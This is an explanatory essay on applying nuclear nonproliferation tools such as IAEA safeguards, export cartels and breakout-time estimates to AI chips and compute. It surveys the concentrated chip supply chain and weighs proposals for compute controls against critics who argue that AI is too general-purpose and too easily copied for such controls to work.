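# Nuclear Nonproliferation Tools Applied to the Physical Goods AI Depends On

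## What nuclear nonproliferation controls and what AI still depends on

Nuclear nonproliferation is the policy of keeping more states and groups from acquiring nuclear weapons. It relies on a treaty, an inspection agency and export rules, most of which control physical things: uranium, plutonium and the machines that produce them. Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have looked to this system as a model. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, recalled in a 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk that OpenAI's founders expected the world to need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The IAEA, or International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects nuclear sites.

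A trained AI model is a file, and files are hard to control. But the strongest models are trained in large data centers full of specialized chips, and only a handful of companies can make those chips or the equipment used to produce them. Whether tools designed for uranium would suit this hardware depends on how the nuclear nonproliferation system works and what the hardware consists of.

### Why the material is the hard part

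Bomb designs did not stay secret for long. Robichaud writes that a 1949 US intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet weapon, and that the Soviet Union tested one within months. North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa, all countries of modest means, later built their own. The limiting factor in building a bomb is fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction.

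Uranium from a mine is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. Of the two, only uranium-235 can sustain an explosive chain reaction. They are almost identical chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in weight. It turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in fast centrifuges, where the heavier molecules drift outward. Each pass shifts the balance only slightly, so the gas has to go through a long series of machines. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons designers want about 90 percent.

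Suppose an enrichment plant feeds in natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235, and discards waste that still holds 0.3 percent. By mass balance, each kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent requires (90 − 0.3) ÷ (0.711 − 0.3), or about 218 kilograms of feed, and a simple bomb requires some tens of kilograms of the enriched product. Roughly 70 percent of the separation work goes into enriching natural uranium to 5 percent, so most of the work is already done once a state has a large stock of reactor-grade uranium. A civilian enrichment plant is therefore sensitive even when everything in it is legal.

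Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Recovering it requires reprocessing, which means dissolving the intensely radioactive spent fuel rods behind heavy shielding and extracting the plutonium chemically. Like uranium enrichment, this takes large plants and specialized equipment, and usually years.

### The treaty, the agency and the tools

Governments called for controls on atomic energy twelve years before there was an international agency to run them. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for "effective enforceable safeguards", but conceded that no safeguards could by themselves stop a nation bent on aggression. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) traces what followed. Talks at the United Nations failed, so exporting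 states made their own arrangements, in which buyers declared that imports were for peaceful use and some sellers sent inspectors to check. President Eisenhower proposed an international agency in 1953, and the IAEA was founded in 1957 to both promote and control nuclear energy. Its first safeguards, the measures that check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material or equipment, covered one research reactor in Japan that ran on Canadian uranium.

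The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), concluded in 1968 and in force since 1970, greatly expanded the IAEA's job. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They agree not to transfer nuclear weapons to others and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Every other party agrees never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on its nuclear material, while keeping the right to civilian nuclear technology. Robichaud counts 191 signatories. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

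The agency has only the powers that states accept. According to Carlson and colleagues, when inspectors find a breach, the director general reports it to the agency's Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and refers the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or order military action.

States use several tools to support the treaty. Members of supplier groups agree on what they will export and on what terms. The main one, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, dates from 1974, the year India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear device. In an end-use check, officials confirm that an exported item is with the approved buyer and is being used for the stated purpose. In material accounting, plant operators keep records of their uranium and plutonium, and the IAEA measures the stock against those records. Inspectors visit the sites that states declare,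 and they get more information and wider access in states under the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement from the 1990s. Robichaud counted 140 such states. Seals and cameras show whether anyone moved material between visits. Technology denial means refusing to sell the most sensitive equipment, especially for enrichment and reprocessing. Under the peaceful-use bargain, states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology.

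How much credit these tools deserve is disputed. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s, but only nine have nuclear weapons today. Robichaud argues that the number stayed low because most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against acquiring nuclear weapons. Controls raised the costs, American and Soviet security guarantees reduced the benefits, and a norm against acquiring the weapons developed alongside both.

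### The hardware behind AI

The physical side of AI is a chain of goods rather than a single scarce substance like enriched uranium. The chain ends in compute, the calculating capacity used to train and run models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, single out compute among the inputs to AI because chips are physical objects and very few companies control several of the steps in making them, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to share.

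The chain begins with lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon with light. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines that use it. Inside them, lasers vaporize drops of tin 50,000 times a second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Analysts cited in Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026) put ASML's share of all lithography, old and new, at about 90 percent. Nikon and Canon of Japan and SMEE of China compete only in the older deep-ultraviolet machines. ASML took in $27.5 billion from equipment in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. It cannot keep up with its orders, and demand will probably exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). China is trying to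 build its own EUV machines. The startup Langdao Silex recently showed a prototype EUV light source and promised a commercial version in three to five years, but experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within the next decade.

ASML's machines go to chip factories, and the dominant manufacturer for AI is TSMC of Taiwan, which makes chips that other companies design. Counterpoint Research (2026) gives TSMC 75 percent of revenue among contract chipmakers, or foundries, in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung of South Korea at 6 percent and China's SMIC at 5. Those shares include old and simple chips, so they are only a rough guide to who can make the most advanced ones. Galen Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC expects TSMC to reach 44 percent in 2026 on a broader measure that includes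 companies manufacturing their own designs. TSMC is also not always first to market with a new generation of chips. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometer chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) did not expect TSMC's first until the third.

An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data unless very fast memory sits right beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, serves this purpose, and three companies make practically all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea had 50 percent of the market, Samsung 33 and Micron of the United States 18 (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding), according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein,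 based on Korean export statistics, that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion to $7.6 billion. China's CXMT has risen to 10 percent of the wider market for working memory but does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM ranking.

The processor and memory must then be joined in a step called advanced packaging, which has become a bottleneck of its own. TSMC leads here too. Its CoWoS method mounts the processor and memory stacks side by side on a shared base with dense wiring between them. Zeng puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 125,000 wafers a month. The main independent packaging firms are ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States.

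The finished products carry the names of their designers, most of whom own no factories. Nvidia is by far the largest. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put its share of AI computing power at about three-fifths in November 2026. Because chips differ so much in strength, analysts convert them into equivalents of one older Nvidia model, the H100. The research group behind Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, on paper, by the H100's figure. Real performance can differ from the specification, and most of the group's estimates carry an uncertainty range of about a factor of two. The estimates in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* use the same unit, for shipments in the last quarter of 2025:

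| Designer | H100 equivalents shipped | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | about 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | about 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | about 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | about 3% |

Most of these chips end up in the data centers of a few very large firms. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent. Owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading model developers, rent nearly all their computing capacity from cloud providers.

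Power is the last link and the least concentrated. Electricity comes from ordinary grids and on-site generators, and no company or country dominates it as ASML dominates lithography, though three manufacturers (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries) build most large gas turbines. However, AI's power use is large enough to notice easily. The computing fleet that OpenAI uses drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 2025 figure is enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

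### Training, running and weights

This equipment does two kinds of work. In training, a developer starts with a model whose internal numbers are close to random, shows it enormous amounts of text or other data, and has it predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the model's predictions. Over trillions of words, the model learns to write, translate or program. Further training, with human feedback or with problems whose answers a computer can check, refines the model.

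This process produces the model's weights, the numbers the developer has paid for. A trillion weights, at one byte each, take up about a terabyte and fit on a drive the size of a matchbox.

Running a model, which engineers call inference, means feeding a user's question through the fixed weights to compute an answer. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a popular service produces answers for hundreds of millions of people, and a developer can run many copies of a model at once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to run models for customers and the rest for research and development. Final training runs take only part of the research share. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments.

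### How these goods differ from uranium

Chips and fissile material are comparable because both are scarce, physical and hard to produce. But they differ in at least three ways that affect how nuclear nonproliferation tools would apply to chips.

AI chips are ordinary commercial goods that companies sell in the millions. If the average chip matched Google's TPUv7, which Epoch AI rates as equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, the shipments in the table above would come to nearly two million chips in three months. Nvidia alone reported $89 billion of data-center revenue in one quarter of 2026, according to Semafor's *Nvidia posts blowout quarter amid sustained chip demand* (2026). Weapons-grade uranium and separated plutonium have few civilian customers, and no government has had to track them through a market like this.

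Chips also emit no radiation. Uranium and plutonium give off gamma rays and neutrons that instruments can detect, and enrichment plants shed particles that inspectors collect on cotton swipes. A crate of AI chips gives off nothing that would distinguish it from a crate of other electronics. Chips become conspicuous only in bulk, through the buildings, cooling and power that a large cluster needs.

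Finally, a trained model can be copied. Careful accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium because some of the material is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. The copy will run on any suitable chips, in any country, without being trained again.

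## The case for treating AI chips like fissile material

Building a nuclear bomb requires fissile material, which is hard to get. Supporters of chip controls think that AI developers depend on chips in much the same way, and that governments able to control chips can therefore influence who builds the strongest models. A small group of researchers, some of whom then worked for OpenAI, developed the argument in 2023 and 2024.

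### Why compute and not something else

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other things a developer needs. They rate each one, and the finished model, on four properties that matter to a regulator.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Easy to withhold | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
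| Easy to measure | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgments, but the reasons behind the first column are fairly concrete. Large clusters are detectable because they need an industrial building, a grid connection and permits. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs 2,500 servers and about 25 megawatts, before cooling or storage. Chips are simple to withhold because whoever holds one can unplug it, and because two users cannot have the same capacity at once. Algorithms are much harder to withhold, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Chips are also measurable, since officials can count them and read their speed and memory from the specifications.

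AI chips look easier to control than nuclear equipment in that their supply chain is more concentrated. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group watches has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in the chip supply chain have only one. That could change, because China is trying to build an alternative. The think tank CEPA cites a US official's estimate that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Huawei's target for 2026 is 600,000 of its top model, which would still be small beside Nvidia's output but is at least three times the official's ceiling for 2025.

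Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate how people use AI, as they do with most products, but think those rules alone would come too late for the worst dangers. A single copy of a model may run on a few dozen chips, which nobody would notice. Thieves could steal the weights, and criminals or hostile states would ignore the rules. Training, by contrast, still requires thousands of chips, usually in one place.

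### The limits of the uranium comparison

Sastry and colleagues make this comparison in an appendix. Miners and mills turn ore into uranium concentrate, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or bomb material. Chip factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model, which may or may not be dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both include an intermediate step that can be measured.

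The match between AI chips and fissile material is loose, and proponents of the comparison correct it in a footnote. An enrichment plant processes uranium, whereas a chip does the processing. A chip is closer to a centrifuge, and a data center to an enrichment plant. If so, the nuclear rules that fit chips best are those for enrichment equipment, not uranium.

Nonproliferation officials worry about "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one bomb, which depends on how many centrifuges it has. A similar calculation is possible for chips, which play the role of centrifuges in this comparison. Developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, and several governments adopted 10²⁶ FLOP as the level at which a training run deserves scrutiny. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40 percent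 of its rated speed, then 20,000 of them perform 8 × 10¹⁸ a second and reach 10²⁶ in about 145 days. With 100,000 chips it takes about 29 days. A government that knows how many chips a rival has therefore knows something about what the rival can train and how soon.

The authors admit several other limits. Enriched uranium has few uses, while a capable model has many. Many of the IAEA's inspection methods depend on radiation, which chips do not emit. The nuclear institutions took decades of hard bargaining to build, mostly in reaction to crises.

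The most serious limit of the comparison is that published model weights let a moderately skilled person skip the training run altogether. Nuclear history has no obvious parallel, since bomb designs are of little use without fissile material. Sastry and colleagues conclude that developers need strong security and that governments should set up controls before dangerous weights are widely available. These measures are a reasonable answer to theft but a weaker one to a developer who chooses to publish.

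They also concede that the controls will become less effective over time. Better chips and algorithms keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability, so compute policy may determine when and to whom a capability spreads, but not whether it does. They still call the nuclear record "a proof of concept for an institutional design", because governments have kept a dangerous, sought-after technology under some control for decades and no terrorist has ever used a nuclear weapon.

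### Whether anyone could check compliance

Restrictions mean little if cheats go unnoticed. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looked at how governments had dealt with this problem under three kinds of nuclear agreement:

- **Nonproliferation treaties**, meaning the NPT and five regional treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones. All of them rely on IAEA safeguards.
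- **Arms limitation treaties** between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. The early ones relied on satellites. Since 1987 most have also let each side inspect the other's missile sites.
- **Test bans.** Sensors listen for the shock waves of distant explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. An international network of 300 stations does most of this work.

In each group, Baker found no known major failure of the strongest widely used verification system. The sensor network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. No state has acquired nuclear weapons while party to the NPT, though seven pursued them. The weaker systems did worse. Ordinary NPT safeguards focused on facilities that states declared, and the IAEA missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

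Baker acknowledges that the good record rests on few tests. Only one state, Iran, is known to have pursued a weapons program while under the stricter Additional Protocol. Inspectors there found uranium particles at undeclared sites but could not establish what had happened. The IAEA also depends on national intelligence agencies to tell it where to look, so an AI inspectorate without that help would start from a worse position than the IAEA.

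Baker's argument about AI is narrower than the paper's title suggests, covering only the training of models on thousands of specialized chips. Baker assumes that the chips contain some checking mechanism, such as an activity log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Baker then asks whether the main objections governments raised in nuclear negotiations would be any harder to meet for AI.

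The obvious objection is secrecy, because companies would fear that inspectors might carry off data or software. But governments have accepted inspectors very close to their secrets before. The Americans and Soviets told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and states let the IAEA put cameras near sensitive centrifuge designs. Under the New START treaty of 2010, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their technical details. Baker roughly calculates that inspecting large AI data centers would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less. Legal and political resistance is another objection, but strong inspection systems have grown out of weak ones. Safeguards began with research reactors and were seriously extended to secret facilities only after 1991, when it emerged that Iraq had nearly built a bomb in buildings next to the ones inspectors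 visited.

Baker concludes from this that two kinds of preparation are needed. Researchers need to develop chip-checking methods that protect private data, resist attack and are affordable. Governments need to set up an initial, incomplete verification system, with legal powers broad enough to let them close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. Baker bases the second point on the history of the IAEA. In the 1990s the agency could adopt some improvements by majority vote, and it did so quickly. Improvements that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer, and some states still have not accepted them.

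Baker calls the result "qualified optimism", with a large caveat. Nuclear inspectors weigh material and count missiles, but they have never had to work out what a computer was calculating, and Baker says the nuclear case offers no parallel for that. The comparison holds only if the first preparation succeeds. Baker and several co-authors returned to this problem in 2025 and proposed overlapping layers of verification.

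### An agency with a chips agreement behind it

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a lead author on the Sastry paper, describes what the institutions might look like. Governments would first require companies to report their largest training runs, assess the risks beforehand and submit the models for testing. An International AI Agency would then align these national rules. Like the IAEA, it would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help members benefit from the technology. Belfield expects the agency to grow slowly out of cooperation between government testing institutes, with on-site audits of data centers coming last.

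The Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency its force. The model is Article III of the NPT, under which members may export nuclear material and processing equipment only where IAEA safeguards apply. In Belfield's version, members would refuse to sell large quantities of the newest AI chips to any state that had not met the agency's standards. A state that came into compliance could buy again. Governments would build up to this in stages:

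1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and sellers report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Suppliers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips, for example to confirm their location.
4. Members withhold chips from states outside the system.

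Belfield thinks the threat would work because chips are hard to stockpile. Unlike uranium, they become outdated within a few years or even months, so a state that loses access soon can't compete. Belfield describes the restrictions as "a high fence but a very small yard" because they would affect very little of the market. The newest AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

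Belfield argues that making an AI model is a physical process, even if the finished model may be intangible, in reply to critics who often object to an IAEA for AI on the grounds that software is intangible. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Another jump of that size by 2030 would need some 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of H100 equivalents. The five leading chip designers shipped about 4.5 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, so at that rate 20 million would take them more than a year. Belfield acknowledges that the case depends on training compute continuing to grow, and that it becomes much weaker if larger training runs stop yielding worthwhile gains or if developers learn to spread training across many sites.

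Belfield also warns that the agreement would encourage smuggling, more efficient algorithms and rival chip industries. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it, much as some governments resent the NPT for dividing states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. China might see it as hostile. Belfield responds that US export controls already create most of these problems, and that the agreement would at least offer excluded states a way back in.

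That is fair, but the plan has two weaknesses. First, Belfield thinks the agency would probably start with US allies and without China. An agency that excluded one of the two leading AI powers would resemble a suppliers' club more than the IAEA, which has 178 member states. Second, the national rules are less secure than they looked in 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the US order that required reports on large training runs.

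### Keeping AI from terrorists

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Among the boldest is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They would use nonproliferation against terrorists and rogue states, and rely on deterrence to restrain the great powers. They argue that no great power would dare to seek dominance through superintelligent AI, because its rivals could sabotage the attempt.

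This part of the strategy has three measures. The first, compute security, treats high-end chips as governments treat fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. To stop smuggling, officials would track the chips by monitoring shipments, checking inventories and using features that report a chip's location. The second measure is protecting model weights from theft, and the third is technical safeguards that stop people from misusing the models they can access.

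The narrower aim makes agreement easier, since Washington and Beijing both have reason to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. But it is harder to achieve with chip controls. A state that wants to train a leading model needs tens of thousands of chips, and a decent registry should show if that many go missing. A terrorist group with stolen weights might need only the few dozen chips that run one copy. Against that group, the second lever probably matters more than the first.

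### From limiting the spread to stopping the race

By late 2025 some writers had taken the idea much further, proposing chip controls that apply to everyone, including the countries that already lead. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent any training run above a set threshold through limits built into chips, a worldwide registry and production quotas. They cite the NPT and the IAEA as models and accept that regulators would have to keep revising the threshold as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full draft treaty, led by the United States and China, under which inspectors would verify compliance by tracking AI chips. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) is closer to Belfield and pairs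 restrictions with a promise to share the benefits.

A universal limit is more demanding than the NPT, which let five states keep their weapons. In that respect these proposals look more like the test bans, which apply the same rule to every member.

### What has to be true

The proposals differ, but the case for treating chips like fissile material depends on most of these claims:

- The most dangerous AI will go on needing very large numbers of specialized chips.
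- A few suppliers in cooperating countries will go on making nearly all of those chips, and excluded states will not replace them soon.
- Governments can find out where the chips are and catch most diversions.
- Inspectors can learn enough about how the chips are used without learning the owners' secrets.
- Developers will keep dangerous weights from thieves, and will not publish them.
- Enough governments will fear advanced AI to accept the costs, and will act before a disaster forces them to.

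## The case that nuclear nonproliferation is the wrong model

Critics of the nuclear comparison doubt most of these claims, and some think the comparison itself is harmful. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the defense scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn worry that talk of an IAEA for AI gives people false hope that governments can stop models from spreading, and that it directs attention to weapons when AI matters more for prosperity and broader national security.

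### Scope, inputs and strategic value

Horowitz and Kahn classify AI, but not nuclear technology, as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that, like electricity, has uses across the whole economy. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and nuclear technology's most important use in world politics is the bomb. AI has uses in almost every sector, and even armed forces mostly want it for purposes like decision support. AI also has a low barrier to entry because developers have at least partly opened up many advanced models, which anyone can download and modify.

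They take seriously the worry that a model could teach an unskilled person to build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, though in June 2025 they were uncertain whether the danger was real. They add that AI is only one of several things that make such weapons easier to acquire. Another is having more physics PhDs, and governments do not regulate degrees as they regulate weapons. This comparison is weak because a doctorate takes years and gives the knowledge to one person, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of a model for people it has never met.

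Horowitz and Kahn's central argument is about excludability, the extent to which an owner can keep others from using something. Suppliers can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. The closest equivalent in AI is compute. They accept that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia dominate its supply, but think this gives governments much less control than it seems. Smugglers have reportedly taken advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale, and Chinese companies can in time learn to make what they can't buy. Better algorithms and model designs can also make up for weaker chips. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, fears that simply adding compute may stop producing breakthroughs. Developers still spend heavily on Nvidia's chips, which suggests they don't share that fear yet.

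Horowitz and Kahn overstate the contrast when they write that nuclear technology depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. Uranium ore is fairly common. Bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are scarce because few states have mastered the plants that make them, and chips are scarce for much the same reason. A state can escape either shortage by building its own industry, so the real difference is how fast it can do that and how much it gains by trying. The critics have a point here, because a chip industry can pay for itself, while a bomb program costs a state money for as long as it runs.

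Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how much quality matters. A state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even one old, crude bomb changes how other governments treat it. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Israeli and US strikes on the Iranian nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow as a sign of how much that first bomb matters. AI is more like aircraft carriers or machine guns, whose value depends on how good they are. This is a problem for any nonproliferation regime, which needs a clear line to enforce. The NPT could draw its line at exploding a nuclear device, but the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for AI training marks no such natural break, since a model trained with slightly less computation is only slightly weaker.

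Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting lead and so make AI an all-or-nothing prize, but they call the concept "ambiguous and unproven". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their whole strategy on the opposite judgment. Someone who shares that judgment could accept everything Horowitz and Kahn write about ordinary AI and still want nuclear-style controls on the most advanced systems.

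### The regime as a cartel

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials", whose members agree to sell to countries that want energy and refuse those intent on getting weapons. Such a cartel works only while its members control something that nobody can get without them, and Horowitz and Kahn see no such thing in AI.

Refusing to sell also creates a profitable market for substitutes. Export controls on a general-purpose technology therefore give governments only limited time before competitors catch up. Horowitz and Kahn want governments to decide how to use that time, for example to extend a technical lead or win more of the market, and to stop expecting controls to keep the technology from spreading.

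Open models also make the cartel's task harder. Suppose free models slightly behind the best are good enough for most businesses, for criminals, and for core military work such as intelligence, logistics and autonomous systems. States would then have much less reason to stockpile controlled chips, and governments could not limit the consequential uses of AI by watching a few leading companies.

The word "cartel" suits the Nuclear Suppliers Group better than the NPT. A cartel doesn't need its customers' consent, but under the NPT more than 180 states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, including some that could have built them. The comparison with AI still fails if that consent is set aside. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the nuclear regime to a global consensus about one specific and destructive use, and governments have no such consensus about AI.

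### No line between civil and military AI

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) think the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI mostly fails, because governments can separate peaceful nuclear programs from military ones but cannot do the same for AI. They do acknowledge that bombs and advanced models both need finite physical inputs, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's compute.

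The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. The partners receive fuel for light-water reactors, the common kind of power reactor. In return, they agree not to enrich uranium or use heavy-water reactors, which are better suited to producing plutonium. AI has no equivalent of this promise. A system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and one that drafts mass emails for a business could also write disinformation.

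Klyman and Piliero overstate how clearly nuclear technology divides into civilian and military uses. They write that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, but France reprocesses spent fuel to make new reactor fuel, and civilian enrichment is ambiguous too. Still, an inspector can tell how close a uranium sample is to weapons use by measuring its share of uranium-235. Testers can measure an AI model's ability in chemistry, but that ability is equally useful to drug makers and poisoners.

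Another difference is that governments have run nuclear weapons programs from the start, whereas companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. It is also fairly easy to notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists moving across a border, while openly releasing a model takes one upload. Klyman and Piliero concede that chip restrictions can limit who builds the most advanced models, but they think that once someone has built one, keeping it from spreading or being misused is "next to impossible".

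### Why one chokepoint may not hold

Horowitz, Kahn, Klyman and Piliero all wrote before the latest round of American legislation. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, takes that legislation into account, including the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make companies verify that their AI chips stay in authorized locations. Such bills rest on the assumption that chips are the chokepoint of AI. That assumption was sound during the Cold War, when hardware almost entirely determined computing power, but Chatham House thinks it no longer holds for AI.

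Enforcement is one problem, since demand is so strong that sellers in third countries have allegedly begun supplying a grey market for China. Another is that developers now get large gains from better algorithms and more efficient ways of running models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a strong model for far less than its US competitors had spent, which Chatham House credits to better memory management and synthetic training data. Countries also compete to use AI across their economies, and smaller models that don't need the best chips may be enough for that.

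If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could then train it in 16 days instead of 145. But an owner of 200,000 chips would have the same algorithms and could train a much stronger model. Better algorithms therefore defeat a chip control meant to keep a rival below a fixed level of ability, and do less harm to one meant to keep the rival behind. Nuclear nonproliferation is a policy of the first kind, so this objection counts against the nuclear model more than against export controls in general.

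Chatham House concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and recommends using several at once. Governments could set compute thresholds for training, restrict who may send queries to a model and at what scale, and verify customers who use advanced systems through the cloud. Evading all three would be much harder than evading one. Allies would have to run the controls jointly, because smugglers and others exploit gaps between national rules.

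This criticism is milder than it first appears. Thresholds and cloud checks are themselves controls on compute, and the nuclear regime has never relied on one barrier either. It combines inspectors, export licenses, seals and intelligence agencies so that each can make up for the others' failures. Chatham House also concedes that US controls do seem to limit the computing resources of Chinese companies. Its complaint about American inconsistency may matter more in practice. In May 2025, President Trump scrapped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted access to US chips. He later relaxed controls on Nvidia's H200 chip while Congress pushed to tighten them. These shifts make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, whose companies are part of the same supply chain, to plan their own policies.

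### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that denying China chips hands the market to Chinese rivals. In remarks prepared for two House committees on December 1, 2026, he warned that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market in which to expand its scale, technology and standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," Huang said, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He was referring to mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier.

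The reasoning is that Chinese companies cut off from Nvidia will buy chips from Huawei, paying for its next generation of chips, and that their programmers will write software for Huawei's hardware. Other countries might then adopt the Chinese system too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*, Chinese developers already rely more on domestic chips, though local companies have yet to match CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on Nvidia hardware.

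Two days after the House interview, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, in the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that the United States is best off if the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He also accepted some limits, saying that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, and that no company can stop smuggling alone.

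This argument has a parallel within the nuclear nonproliferation system, where supplier states sell reactor fuel partly so that buyers will not build their own enrichment plants. But those buyers accept inspections and promise to use the fuel peacefully, whereas buyers of Nvidia chips make no comparable commitment about what they will train.

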